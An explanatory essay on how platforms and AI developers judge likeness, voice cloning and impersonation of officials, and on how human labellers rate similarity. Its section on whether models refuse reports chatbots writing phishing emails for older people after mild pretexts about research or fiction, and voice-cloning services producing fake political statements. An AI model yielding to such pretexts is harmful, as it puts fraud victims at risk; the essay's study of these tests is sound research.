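YouTube searches for likenesses of people who have enrolled in its likeness detection program, which began as a pilot with creators in 2025. The program expanded to some officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to entertainers, including those without a channel, the next month, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). By May it covered every creator aged 18 or over, though not in every country (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026).

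To enrol, a person submits government identification and a short video of their face. YouTube creates a template from the video and pictures from the person's own uploads, then compares it once with each new upload. It does not scan older videos. The software also detects the faces of everyone else in a video, but YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled.

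A match doesn't prove that a video is fake. YouTube warns that enrolled creators may find real footage of themselves in the results, since a real clip should match its subject better than any imitation. The creator reviews each match and can request removal under the privacy rules, make a copyright complaint or leave the video up. YouTube can refuse to remove a video, for example because it is parody.

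Since August 2026 an enrolled person has also been able to make a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. Rijo lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute it: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the content wasn't made or altered with AI; or the claimed content isn't in the video. Labelling a video as AI-generated is not a defence, even though it may prevent deception, so YouTube evidently treats control over one's likeness as a separate interest.

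Opening enrolment to more people brings back some of the false matches that searching everyone would produce. If ten million people enrolled and the software compared each new face with all of them at a false match rate of 1 in a million, each new face would produce ten false matches on average. Sending matches to the enrolled person for review makes this tolerable, because a wrong match takes a minute of that person's attention instead of blocking a video. YouTube has called the number of removals so far "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. This could mean that harmful fakes are rare, that the software misses them or that creators choose to leave them up.

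In October 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a test of face recognition to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures. The software compares faces with the celebrities' own profile pictures only when other signs already suggest a scam, so it checks far fewer faces in legitimate advertisements.

YouTube has only recently begun checking voices. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra signal to make face matches more accurate. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 YouTube began to roll out a separate tool that searches for AI-generated imitations of participating singers' singing. The artist decides whether to request removal. Because the tool looks for AI-generated content, it should not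 cover a human impressionist such as Hedwig.

### What listeners hear

In 2024 OpenAI used voice matching to detect when an output differed from an approved voice, rather than when it resembled a real person's. ChatGPT's voice mode was supposed to speak only in a few preset voices, but in testing GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user. OpenAI added a classifier that compared the output with the chosen preset as the model spoke, and stopped the output if the voices no longer matched. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 96 per cent of the English clips it flagged were real deviations.

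This design needed no list of people to protect, because any voice other than the approved one failed. But it could not detect whether an approved voice itself resembled a real person. It would also have been of little use for Sora, which had to produce many different voices. For Sora, OpenAI relied on enrolment and consent.

Listeners are fairly easy to convince that a cloned voice is the original. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' commercial service, using two recorded prompts per speaker. They then played 304 people pairs of clips in which the words differed and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning that some of the voices might be artificial.

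| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11.1% |

In the last row, listeners usually heard two people, so they weren't simply accepting every pair. Barrington and colleagues had made this comparison difficult by using a voice embedding to pair each speaker with their closest match among the others. These pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. A speaker's closest match in a collection is therefore not necessarily a convincing soundalike.

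Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real clips and 60.8 per cent of the clones, which means many listeners who would recognise the speaker would not notice that the voice was artificial. A rule based on whether a clip sounds fake to graders will give different results from one based on whose voice they hear.

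These listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas *Midler* and the Senate bill concern people whom somebody can identify. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that listeners who know a voice well are harder to fool, because people form detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends. If so, choosing an observer who knows the person could make a finding of similarity either more or less likely. The illustrator's sister is the person most likely to recognise her in a picture, but she may also be the first to notice that a cloned voice isn't hers.

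### The dispute over Sky

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a ChatGPT voice called Sky, which reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson. She had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration. Johansson disclosed that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. He had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She wrote that even her closest friends couldn't tell the voice from hers. OpenAI withdrew it within about a week of the demonstration.

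OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson. *The Washington Post*, which reviewed documents and recordings, reported that the actress's voice sounded identical to Sky and that OpenAI's casting call had not mentioned Johansson or asked for an imitation of her.

Altman's approaches and his post suggest that OpenAI wanted listeners to think of Johansson, at least by the time of the launch, but the casting records suggest that it didn't create the voice by imitating her. In *Midler*, the agency turned to Hedwig only after Midler refused, and it told Hedwig to copy Midler's record. A court applying that case to Sky would have to decide whether promoting an existing resemblance is the same as deliberately imitating someone.

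The public impression was strong but hard to interpret, because many people heard the voice after learning about Altman's post or reading headlines about Johansson. The product was also a talking AI assistant, like the one in the film. As with Samsung's robot, the setting may have reminded people of the person as much as the voice did. To measure how much the voice contributed, a developer would need to play Sky to people who hadn't heard of the dispute, alongside other actresses reading the same words.

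A third result came from researchers at Arizona State University, who used voice-similarity software to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses at the request of the broadcaster NPR. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 per cent of theirs, which leaves roughly a dozen at least as close, and the software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar than Johansson. A filter loose enough to stop Sky would also have flagged several actresses whom hardly anyone had mentioned, and Sky would probably have passed one strict enough to tell Johansson from Hathaway.

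OpenAI's classifier only checked that the model kept to its preset voice, so it would have approved Sky every time. The Senate bill, had it been law, would have tested whether Sky was readily identifiable as Johansson, and the consent of the actress who voiced Sky would not have affected that test. Such a rule protects Johansson from a company that exploits the resemblance after she has refused. It could also prevent a less famous actress from licensing her natural voice because a star happens to sound like her.

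## When an output passes itself off as a public official

A letter from an invented tax inspector demanding payment by Friday imitates an office, not a person, so likeness rules don't cover it. It can resemble a real letter from the tax office in three ways. *Claimed authority* is the power the writer claims to have, such as the power to fine the reader or freeze a bank account. *Insignia and format* include the seal, case number and layout. The *channel* is the email address, phone number or account that sends the message. What the recipient is likely to believe depends on all three together.

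A close resemblance in one respect can make up for a poor one in another. One line of text from what looks like a ministry's number may convince more people than perfect letterhead sent from a free email account. This is awkward for developers because the sender chooses the channel after the model has written the claim of authority and sometimes drawn the seal.

### What the laws require

Section 912 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021) makes it a crime to pretend to be a federal officer or employee, but only if the impostor also acts as one or uses the role to demand or obtain money, a document or something else of value. The maximum prison sentence is three years, according to Justia's *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020). A demand is enough even if the victim refuses to pay, and the imitation doesn't have to be good.

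An earlier version of the statute required an intent to defraud. In *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943), the Supreme Court read those words to mean only that the impostor had tried to deceive someone into doing what they would not otherwise have done. Congress dropped the words in 1948. A person who poses as an FBI agent to learn somebody's address can therefore break the law without seeking money.

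Prosecutors rarely use the section. TRAC's *Officer or employee of the United States*, a page of federal enforcement statistics, lists 21 prosecutions and 16 convictions for the 2026 fiscal year as of June. People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). These figures are not directly comparable because the losses include scams by fake businesses and fake relatives, and prosecutors can charge many imposters with ordinary fraud instead.

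An FTC rule in force since April 2024 forbids posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either, or falsely claiming an affiliation with one. The rule covers federal, state, local and tribal government. The false claim must be material, which the text in Lexaris' *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* defines as "likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services".

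A violation of the FTC's impersonation rule doesn't require intent. One industry group wanted the rule to cover only impostors with clear intent and specific knowledge, but the FTC refused, as it explained in the Federal Register (2024). To win civil penalties, however, the FTC must show that the impostor knew the conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply such knowledge. The FTC judges conduct from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances. Its examples of impersonation include a government seal on letterhead, a web address such as "govusa.com", and a caller who only implies that he works for the government.

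The rule barely addresses companies whose tools impostors use. The FTC had proposed to ban supplying the means of impersonation, but left out the ban after many commenters feared it would make innocent suppliers liable. Its second proposal, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), returned to suppliers and suggested also protecting private individuals. The agency held a hearing in January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, but the rule's title still mentions only government and businesses. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on platforms whose advertising systems may promote impersonation scams, but it didn't propose specific changes (Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026)).

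A law in England and Wales comes closer to a similarity test. Section 90 of the Police Act 1996 makes it an offence to impersonate a police officer with intent to deceive. It is a separate offence to wear police uniform that gives the wearer an appearance "so nearly resembling that of a member of a police force" as to be calculated to deceive. In *Turner v Shearer* (1972), a case about the same wording in an older Act, the court held that "calculated" meant "likely". The uniform offence therefore depends on how the wearer looks to other people, whatever he intended.

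### What the developers' policies add

OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies ban "impersonation" without defining it. The word ends a list of deceit, fraud, scams and spam, introduced by language about manipulating or deceiving people. This suggests that an impression of a politician is allowed if it is presented as one, though the word by itself could cover that too. A separate clause forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", but neither clause mentions officials or seals.

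OpenAI has more specific rules for its agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on websites for the user. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* forbids impersonating individuals or organisations without consent or legal right. A fake letter from the tax office falls under this rule even if the inspector who signs it doesn't exist, because it impersonates the tax office.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, bars impersonating a living or dead person to deceive others without explicit disclosure. That rule doesn't cover an invented inspector, so Google would have to rely on its bans on fraud and on misleading claims about government. Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy covered invented personas as well as real entities, if the purpose was to mislead people about where content came from.

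| Rule | Intent | Effect | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 912 | A knowing pretence | None needed; an official act or a demand is enough | No minimum resemblance |
| FTC rule | None, but civil penalties require knowledge | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that affects a purchase | Seals and lookalike addresses are only examples |
| Police Act, impersonation | To deceive | None needed | No minimum resemblance |
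| Police Act, uniform | None | Likely to deceive | Close resemblance to an officer |
| OpenAI, impersonation | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| OpenAI, likeness | None stated | Could confuse authenticity | A real person's likeness, used without consent |
| Google | To deceive | None stated | No explicit disclosure |
| Anthropic, 2024 | To mislead about origin | None stated | A real entity or an invented persona |

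### Five requests

A comedian asks for a televised address in which the president appoints his dog to run the central bank. Section 912 doesn't apply, because the comedian isn't acting as president. The FTC says its rule doesn't cover impersonation in political or other non-commercial speech. One commenter had warned that the draft, read literally, would have banned dressing up as an FTC commissioner for Halloween. Writing for a politician isn't a problem in itself either. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* allows campaigns to use the company's models to draft speeches that a person will deliver.

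A grader can safely pass the dog. A deadpan address that declares next Friday a public holiday is harder to judge, because the "satire" label may be gone by the time the speech reaches its readers. The grader has to decide whether the text is recognizable as a joke without the label, and a regular viewer of the programme and a stranger may disagree about that.

A hospital's security manager wants a phishing message that poses as the tax office for a staff course. The laws target people who deceive, and everyone on the course knows the message is fake. If she sends it unannounced to test the staff, it does deceive them, but their employer has approved it and it doesn't affect what anyone buys, so the FTC's rule probably still doesn't apply. OpenAI's agent rules forbid phishing as a way of deceiving others for financial gain or manipulation. A classroom example doesn't do that, although an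 unannounced test arguably manipulates the staff.

The grader can't know whether the user works at a hospital, or whether they will delete the heading "training example" and send the rest to strangers. A model can reduce the risk by inserting explanations of the warning signs between the lines of the message and leaving out any working link. This makes the message more useful for teaching than for theft, but useless for an unannounced test, which has to look genuine.

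The third user wants to be questioned by a detective in a murder mystery. The model plays the detective, tells him he is under arrest and asks where he was on Tuesday. The only person it could deceive asked for the scene, so there is no intent to deceive under the Police Act. A strict grader might still object under another clause in OpenAI's usage policies, which forbids implying that the AI holds professional credentials or authorisation. But that clause is part of a rule about licensed advice, so applying it to a fictional detective would be hard to justify.

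The same transcript could come from a website where a company has given its debt-collection chatbot a police officer's name and rank. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that other companies use through OpenAI's API can't tell whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees. A grader reading the transcript can't tell either. But it can look for signs that the user knows this is a game, and it can fail an output in which the detective answers "yes" when the user sincerely asks if they are in real trouble.

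A template letter with a real agency's seal is harder to judge, because the words may all be true. A tax adviser might put the seal above an accurate explanation of a new deduction and sign it with her own name. She isn't posing as an officer, but readers may think the agency has endorsed her, and the FTC's rule also covers false claims of endorsement. A separate federal statute makes it a crime to forge an agency's seal or a facsimile of one. But the agency's own staff and film props departments need such templates for legitimate work.

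A text-only grader may receive only a placeholder for the seal. It can't determine whether the finished page carries the real seal, an invented one or a close imitation, or whether the user has permission to use it. An image check could compare the seal with a collection of genuine ones, but it would need a threshold for eagles and shields that merely look official. The uniform offence in the Police Act suggests a suitable test, whether the resemblance is likely to deceive. A different motto around the edge may not prevent that, since a recipient in a hurry may not read it.

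The hardest of the five requests to judge is the one for a voice message from a named minister, because its text can be the most innocent. "It's me, I'm on my other phone, please call back on this number" contains no seal, threat or demand for money. The message gets all its authority from the voice and the channel, and the grader has access to neither. The grader also can't determine whether the minister consented, as she might if her office wanted to send voters a translated greeting.

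The laws leave gaps here as well. Section 912 protects only federal offices, so it does not cover a fake Italian minister. The FTC's rule requires an effect on conduct regarding goods or services, so it may not cover an impostor who wants a diplomat's secrets. Whether it covers someone posing as a former minister is even less clear, and a group of Rutgers law students told the FTC that the rule leaves a loophole for former officials. OpenAI's likeness clause fits best, because it covers a person's voice whether or not she holds office.

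### Documented cases

In February 2025, Reuters reported that Italian police had frozen nearly a million euros that fraudsters had obtained in the name of Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. The fraudsters had phoned some of Italy's richest businesspeople and asked for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. At least one victim, the oil executive Massimo Moratti, paid after hearing what seemed to be Crosetto's voice. Investigators suspected it was an AI clone.

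In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. In an update that December, the FBI said the activity dated back to 2023 and that the impostors had also contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances.

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025, citing a State Department cable, that someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left AI-generated voice messages for at least two of them, using an account whose display name imitated a government email address. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

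These cases involve real people, so likeness rules could have covered the voices. But the targets were responding to an office as well as a voice, since few of them would have wired money or shared information with a stranger who merely sounded like Crosetto or Rubio. The channel also matters, because a grader that checked only the scripts would have missed the imitation email address, which was outside the text.

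Cases with invented officials get less attention, and agencies seldom record whether AI wrote the message. Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reports that the FTC has removed 19 websites that impersonated it since its rule took effect, and has won more than $80 million for consumers in impersonation cases. Those totals don't separate AI from older methods.

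### Whether models refuse

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran the most direct test of officials' voices in 2024. It tried to make six voice-cloning services imitate eight politicians, including Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Rishi Sunak, who were then in office. It tested each service with five false statements per politician, and 193 of the 240 attempts (80 per cent) produced a convincing clip. The figure is a poor guide to current refusal rates, because the statements were political disinformation rather than requests for money and the services have had two years to change. But in March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found that four of six voice-cloning companies had no effective technical check that the speaker had consented.

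In 2025, Reuters journalists and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots often refused when the purpose was obvious, but most gave in after mild persuasion, such as a claim that the emails were for research or a novel. The team then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked on a link. The test covered phishing in general, so it didn't measure how much more or less willing the chatbots would be to write as a tax inspector. It also didn't measure how many volunteers would have clicked on an email written by a human fraudster.

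The journalists in the Reuters test gave the same excuses that the hospital manager and the mystery player would give honestly. A chatbot that rejected those excuses would have refused more of the journalists' requests, but it would also have refused those two users. Besides the refusal rate, a complete test would therefore measure how often the chatbot wrongly refuses legitimate requests with similar wording.

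### What a strict rule would cost

A rule that a model must never write as a public official would be easy to grade and would stop the tax inspector's letter. It would also block the president's dog, the hospital's course, most crime fiction, and help for a real police force writing an appeal for witnesses. It would especially restrict satire, because a joke about a government usually needs someone to speak for that government.

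The rule would prevent more fraud when the model does something the fraudster couldn't easily do alone. Anyone can write a two-line demand for unpaid tax, so refusing to write one probably achieves little. The main exceptions are fraudsters who need thousands of personalised letters, or a letter in a language they write badly. A developer can look for them partly by checking an account's pattern of requests. A minister's voice is much harder to fake without software. Few trainers or novelists need a realistic recording of a serving minister, and a satirist can usually work with an obvious impression or a spoken disclosure.

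A developer has good reason to be stricter about cloned voices and genuine seals than about text. Banning all text that claims official authority would mostly affect writers and teachers. It would be better to ban ready-to-send messages that name a real agency and demand money or a password, although a security manager who wants to test her staff unannounced would still need another way to show she has permission.

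## How people label similarity, and how far they agree

Developers use people's judgements of similarity to choose a cut-off for similarity software and to check whether an automated grader applies a rule as intended. They collect these judgements in a labelled set, such as a few hundred generated pictures, each paired with a published drawing and judged by several people (labellers, or annotators). How a developer builds this set can change how much resemblance counts as too much, even if the wording of the rule stays the same.

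### Choosing the pairs

If a developer paired generated pictures with the illustrator's drawings at random, almost every pair would be plainly different. Labellers would agree about them, but the developer would learn nothing about the night train. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, where annotators judged which of two story summaries from Wikipedia was more like a third. The researchers used embeddings to find stories that were at least somewhat alike, put each question to two language models, and kept only the cases where the models gave different answers. Human annotators then disagreed on 406 of the remaining 1,237 cases, about a third.

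*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports 86 per cent agreement on a similar question across 100 sampled cases. Agreement was lower when annotators had to choose between stories by different models, which tend to resemble each other. The two projects used different stories, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers picked the cases.

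Easy pairs can therefore make a rule or grader look more reliable than it is. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* tested its automated evaluators on pairs the researchers had written to be typical of a given level of similarity. The evaluators did well, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show they would match a court's judgment of disputed material. Hard pairs are more useful for locating a threshold, but they exaggerate how often people disagree in ordinary use.

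The mix of pairs may also shift the labellers' own threshold. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe an earlier experiment in which people judged whether dots between blue and purple were blue. When blue dots became rare and people got no feedback, they began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Lyu and colleagues showed novices and medical professionals pictures of white blood cells and cut the share of abnormal cells from 50 to 20 per cent. With feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the change was smaller among professionals. Without feedback, there was little or no such change. Novices who had feedback only in the first half of the experiment stayed reluctant in the second half.

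The participants in these experiments didn't compare artworks, but labellers also work through long batches of ambiguous pictures, often after practising on corrected examples. A practice batch with very few copies might make them slower to flag the night train.

### Writing the question

A developer might ask labellers only whether certain features are present, then decide from their answers whether the rule was broken. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this makes a rule stricter than asking people directly whether an item breaks it. The researchers wrote four simple codes, for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, each of which banned three features. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group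 read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged every item.

The people who only looked for features flagged more violations than the people who judged whether the rule was broken. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference persisted when the researchers explained the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. A developer who asks labellers "Does this repeat the composition of the ferry drawing?" and blocks every "yes" will therefore probably block more pictures than one who shows them the rule and asks whether the picture breaks it.

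Instructions can also name a dimension without saying how to compare things along it. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) discusses a dataset in which people rated how similar two sentences were in a stated respect, such as the number of objects. One annotator may rate 2 and 3 as very similar because they are close, while another rates them as dissimilar because they are unequal. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) relabelled part of this dataset under clearer instructions. For features that either match or don't, annotators could use only the lowest, middle and highest ratings on the five-point scale. Ratings moved towards the ends of the scale, partly because of this restriction. Labellers comparing the illustrator's blues would likewise need to be told whether a neighbouring shade counts as the same colour.

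### What labellers know about the work

American jurors have usually heard how the defendant made the second work before they decide whether it is substantially similar to the first. Under the law, they should ignore this and compare only the works. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) tested whether people can do that.

In their first study, 152 people recruited online rated eight pairs of images from 1 to 7 for similarity. The instructions told everyone to base their answers entirely on the works themselves. One group read that the creator of the second image hadn't known about the first, and the other group read that the creator had copied it. The average rating was 4.28 in the first group and 4.61 in the second, a statistically significant difference. The size of the difference varied a lot between pairs. A pair based on the painting *American Gothic* scored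 almost the same in both groups (4.84 and 4.83), while one pair of rugs scored 3.51 in the first group and 4.20 in the second.

In the second study, each participant rated the similarity of one pair of photographs from 1 to 10, knowing that one was a copy of the other. Some read that the original photographer had spent about two months designing and setting up the shot, and others that it had taken about ten minutes.

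| Original took | Average rating | Rated 1 to 5 | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 6.71 | 25.9% | 20.1% |
| Two months | 7.21 | 17.4% | 28.7% |

If a developer counted ratings of 9 and 10 as "too similar", the story about two months' work would produce over 40 per cent more "too similar" votes for the same two photographs. Other participants read either that the copy had cut the original's sales by over 60 per cent or that sales hadn't changed, and their ratings didn't detectably differ. But that comparison had only 141 participants, while the one about labour had 352.

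Balganesh and colleagues suggest that people who know about copying may look harder for similarities, or may want to punish the copier and adjust their ratings to suit. The labour result fits the second explanation better, since learning how long a photograph took doesn't reveal any new similarity. But people should also have wanted to punish the copier more when the copy ruined the original's sales, and the ratings show no sign of that. The effects were modest, and the researchers had chosen pairs that were neither nearly identical nor unrelated. Knowing about copying would probably affect ratings most for pictures like the night train and least for a tracing.

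*AI Artists on the Stand*, by Avery and Schuster, found a larger effect when it varied who had supposedly made the picture. Its 397 participants read about a company that wanted marketing images in the style of an emerging painter. Half read that a human designer had made the image, and half that an AI generator had. Both groups saw the same pictures, and the instructions said that a shared style doesn't make two works substantially similar. On a scale from 0 to 6, agreement that the works were substantially similar averaged 2.60 among those told a human had made the image and 3.32 among those told an AI had. A second study, about a small business, found a similar gap (2.29 and 2.92).

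Avery and Schuster also asked how much the two pictures resembled each other in appearance. The difference between the averages, 3.81 and 4.10, was not statistically significant. Participants thus seem to have seen roughly the same resemblance but needed less of it to judge against AI. This matters for developers because their labellers normally know that a model made everything they are judging. To remove the effect, a developer could mix in pictures made by people and not tell labellers which are which.

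It makes sense to show labellers the context that the rule counts, such as consent or whether the user pasted in the song that the model translated, and withhold the rest, such as how many weeks the illustrator spent on the ferry drawing. Labellers also need to see the drawing, because otherwise they can only compare the night train with what they remember of her work.

### Ratings and forced choices

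A rating scale lets the developer choose the threshold after collecting the answers. But one person's 5 may be another's 7, and it is hard to describe the points on a scale precisely enough to prevent this. Hatzel and colleagues avoided the problem by asking annotators which of two stories was closer to a third. This comparison is easier to explain, but it produces no threshold, because annotators must choose one story even if neither is similar to the third.

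The order of the options in a forced choice can also affect the answers. Hatzel and colleagues' annotators chose the first of the two stories about 58 per cent of the time. Every annotator saw the same order, so some of the agreement between them may come from a shared tendency to pick the first option. Varying the order between annotators would have exposed this.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose three labellers judge ten generated pictures against the ferry drawing.

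| Number of pictures | Votes for "acceptable" | Votes for "too similar" | Agreement on each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

The last column gives the share of labeller pairs that agree. Three labellers form three pairs, and when they split two to one, only one of those pairs agrees. The average over all ten pictures is (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.733.

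Some of this agreement would occur even if nobody looked at the pictures. Of the 30 votes, 18 (60 per cent) are for "acceptable" and 12 (40 per cent) for "too similar". Two people who voted at random in these proportions would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. *Fleiss' kappa* is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most that was possible above chance:

κ = (0.733 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.44.

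A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a widely used table, 0.44 counts as "moderate" agreement, but the table's creators based it on personal opinion.

Kappa can be very low even when labellers hardly ever disagree. Suppose that all three labellers accept nine of the ten pictures, which are beach scenes, and that one labeller objects to the tenth. Observed agreement is 0.933. But 29 of the 30 votes are for "acceptable", so people voting at random in that proportion would agree with probability 0.936, and kappa is about −0.03. The set contains almost nothing that would show whether the labellers can tell a copy from an ordinary picture, so one dissenting vote is enough to push kappa below zero, even when the labellers are careful.

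Hatzel and colleagues had a similar result when they also asked annotators to tick which aspects of the stories had contributed significantly to their choice. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Annotators ticked the abstract theme 98.6 per cent of the time, and alpha was only 0.05. Two people ticking at random at that rate would agree about 97 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better than chance. But such lopsided answers can't explain all the low scores, because annotators ticked the story's outcome only 42 per cent of the time and alpha was still just 0.11. A developer should therefore publish the raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside kappa.

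### Merging the votes

Most labelled sets record one verdict per item, usually decided by majority vote. In the ten-picture example, the majority finds six pictures acceptable and four too similar. Four of the ten verdicts had a dissenting vote, but the finished set doesn't distinguish them from the unanimous ones. A grader that gave the minority verdict on all four would score 60 per cent, even though at least one labeller agreed with each of its verdicts. To score 100 per cent, a grader would have to match the majority on the disputed pictures too.

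The voting rule also acts as a threshold. If one vote is enough to flag a picture, the developer flags six of the ten. If a majority is needed, the developer flags four, and if the vote must be unanimous, two.

Hatzel and colleagues obtained a third vote on 208 of their 406 disputed cases and excluded the other 198 from the released set. They estimate that a single annotator is right 78 per cent of the time. By their calculation, a label is right almost 92 per cent of the time if the first two annotators agreed on it, but only 78 per cent of the time if it needed a third vote.

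These estimates assume that every case has a right answer, which is doubtful here. The instructions listed three criteria, the course of events, the outcome and the abstract theme, and deliberately left their weighting open. If one candidate story shares the events and the other shares the ending, two careful annotators can choose differently, and a third vote shows only which weighting is more common.

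### Enforcing one reading or recording several

Whether to merge such votes depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes. In *prescriptive* labelling, the developer has already decided what the rule means and wants every labeller to apply that reading. In *descriptive* labelling, the developer wants to find out what different people think, much as in a survey.

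Suppose two labellers disagree about the night train. Under prescriptive labelling, either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer has to correct one or the other. Under descriptive labelling, the disagreement may be what the developer wanted to learn about, for example if illustrators object to the picture and buyers don't. Taking a majority vote would hide that difference. But descriptive labels also contain mistakes, and the developer can't tell a labeller who clicked the wrong button from one with an unusual opinion. Röttger and colleagues therefore hold that kappa can at best measure how subjective a descriptive question is, not the quality of the labels.

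They illustrated the contrast by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The group giving personal views agreed about as often as the three labellers in the ten-picture example, but its kappa is less than half theirs because its votes were more lopsided. Given the group's agreement rate and kappa, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67 per cent.

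In the hate speech experiment, people who received the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinion. This is the result that matters most for rules like OpenAI's. The 2025 Model Spec's one-sentence rule on creators gives even less guidance than a definition would, so labellers who had only that rule would probably fall back on their own ideas of what respect for an artist requires, though an experiment on hate speech can't prove this.

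High agreement under detailed guidelines shows only that people can follow them. Labellers would also agree closely under a rule that failed every picture containing a lamp, whether or not the pictures were too similar. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that settling on one belief can mean disregarding people who hold another, though written guidelines at least let outsiders see the choice and challenge it. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. If one labeller fails the night train under a clause about composition and another passes it under a clause about style, the developer can see that the guidelines don't specify which clause takes priority.

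### Trained and general readers

The choice of labellers matters as much as their instructions. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduate creative-writing students and AI models imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers saw one human and one AI imitation beside a passage by the real author, without knowing which imitation was AI-written, and chose the one that better captured the author's style. The trained readers were the same 28 students, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

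| AI imitation | Kappa, trained readers | Kappa, general readers | Trained readers preferred | General readers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompt with sample passages | 0.58 | 0.10 | Human, strongly | Neither |
| From a model further trained on the author's books | 0.54 | 0.26 | AI | AI |

For the prompted imitations, the result depended on which group of readers judged them. The group mattered much less after the models had extra training, when the estimated chance of choosing the AI passage was 74 per cent for trained readers and 80 per cent for general readers. The further-trained models' passages shared few words with the originals (ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23), so an overlap filter would have passed the imitations that both groups found closer in style.

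Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to their diverse tastes, but guessing would also produce low agreement. The groups were also paid differently, with trained readers earning $100 for ten comparisons of style and general readers about $15 an hour. Trained readers may also agree more because writing programmes taught them to notice the same things. Their kappa of 0.58 still leaves plenty of disagreement. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* notes that experts also differ over when a character is distinctive enough to protect and when imitation becomes lawful pastiche.

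A rater's familiarity with the reference may matter separately from their training, as it may when people hear a clone of a friend's voice. A bookseller with no art degree who has stocked the illustrator's work for years may recognise her style faster than a painter who has never seen it.

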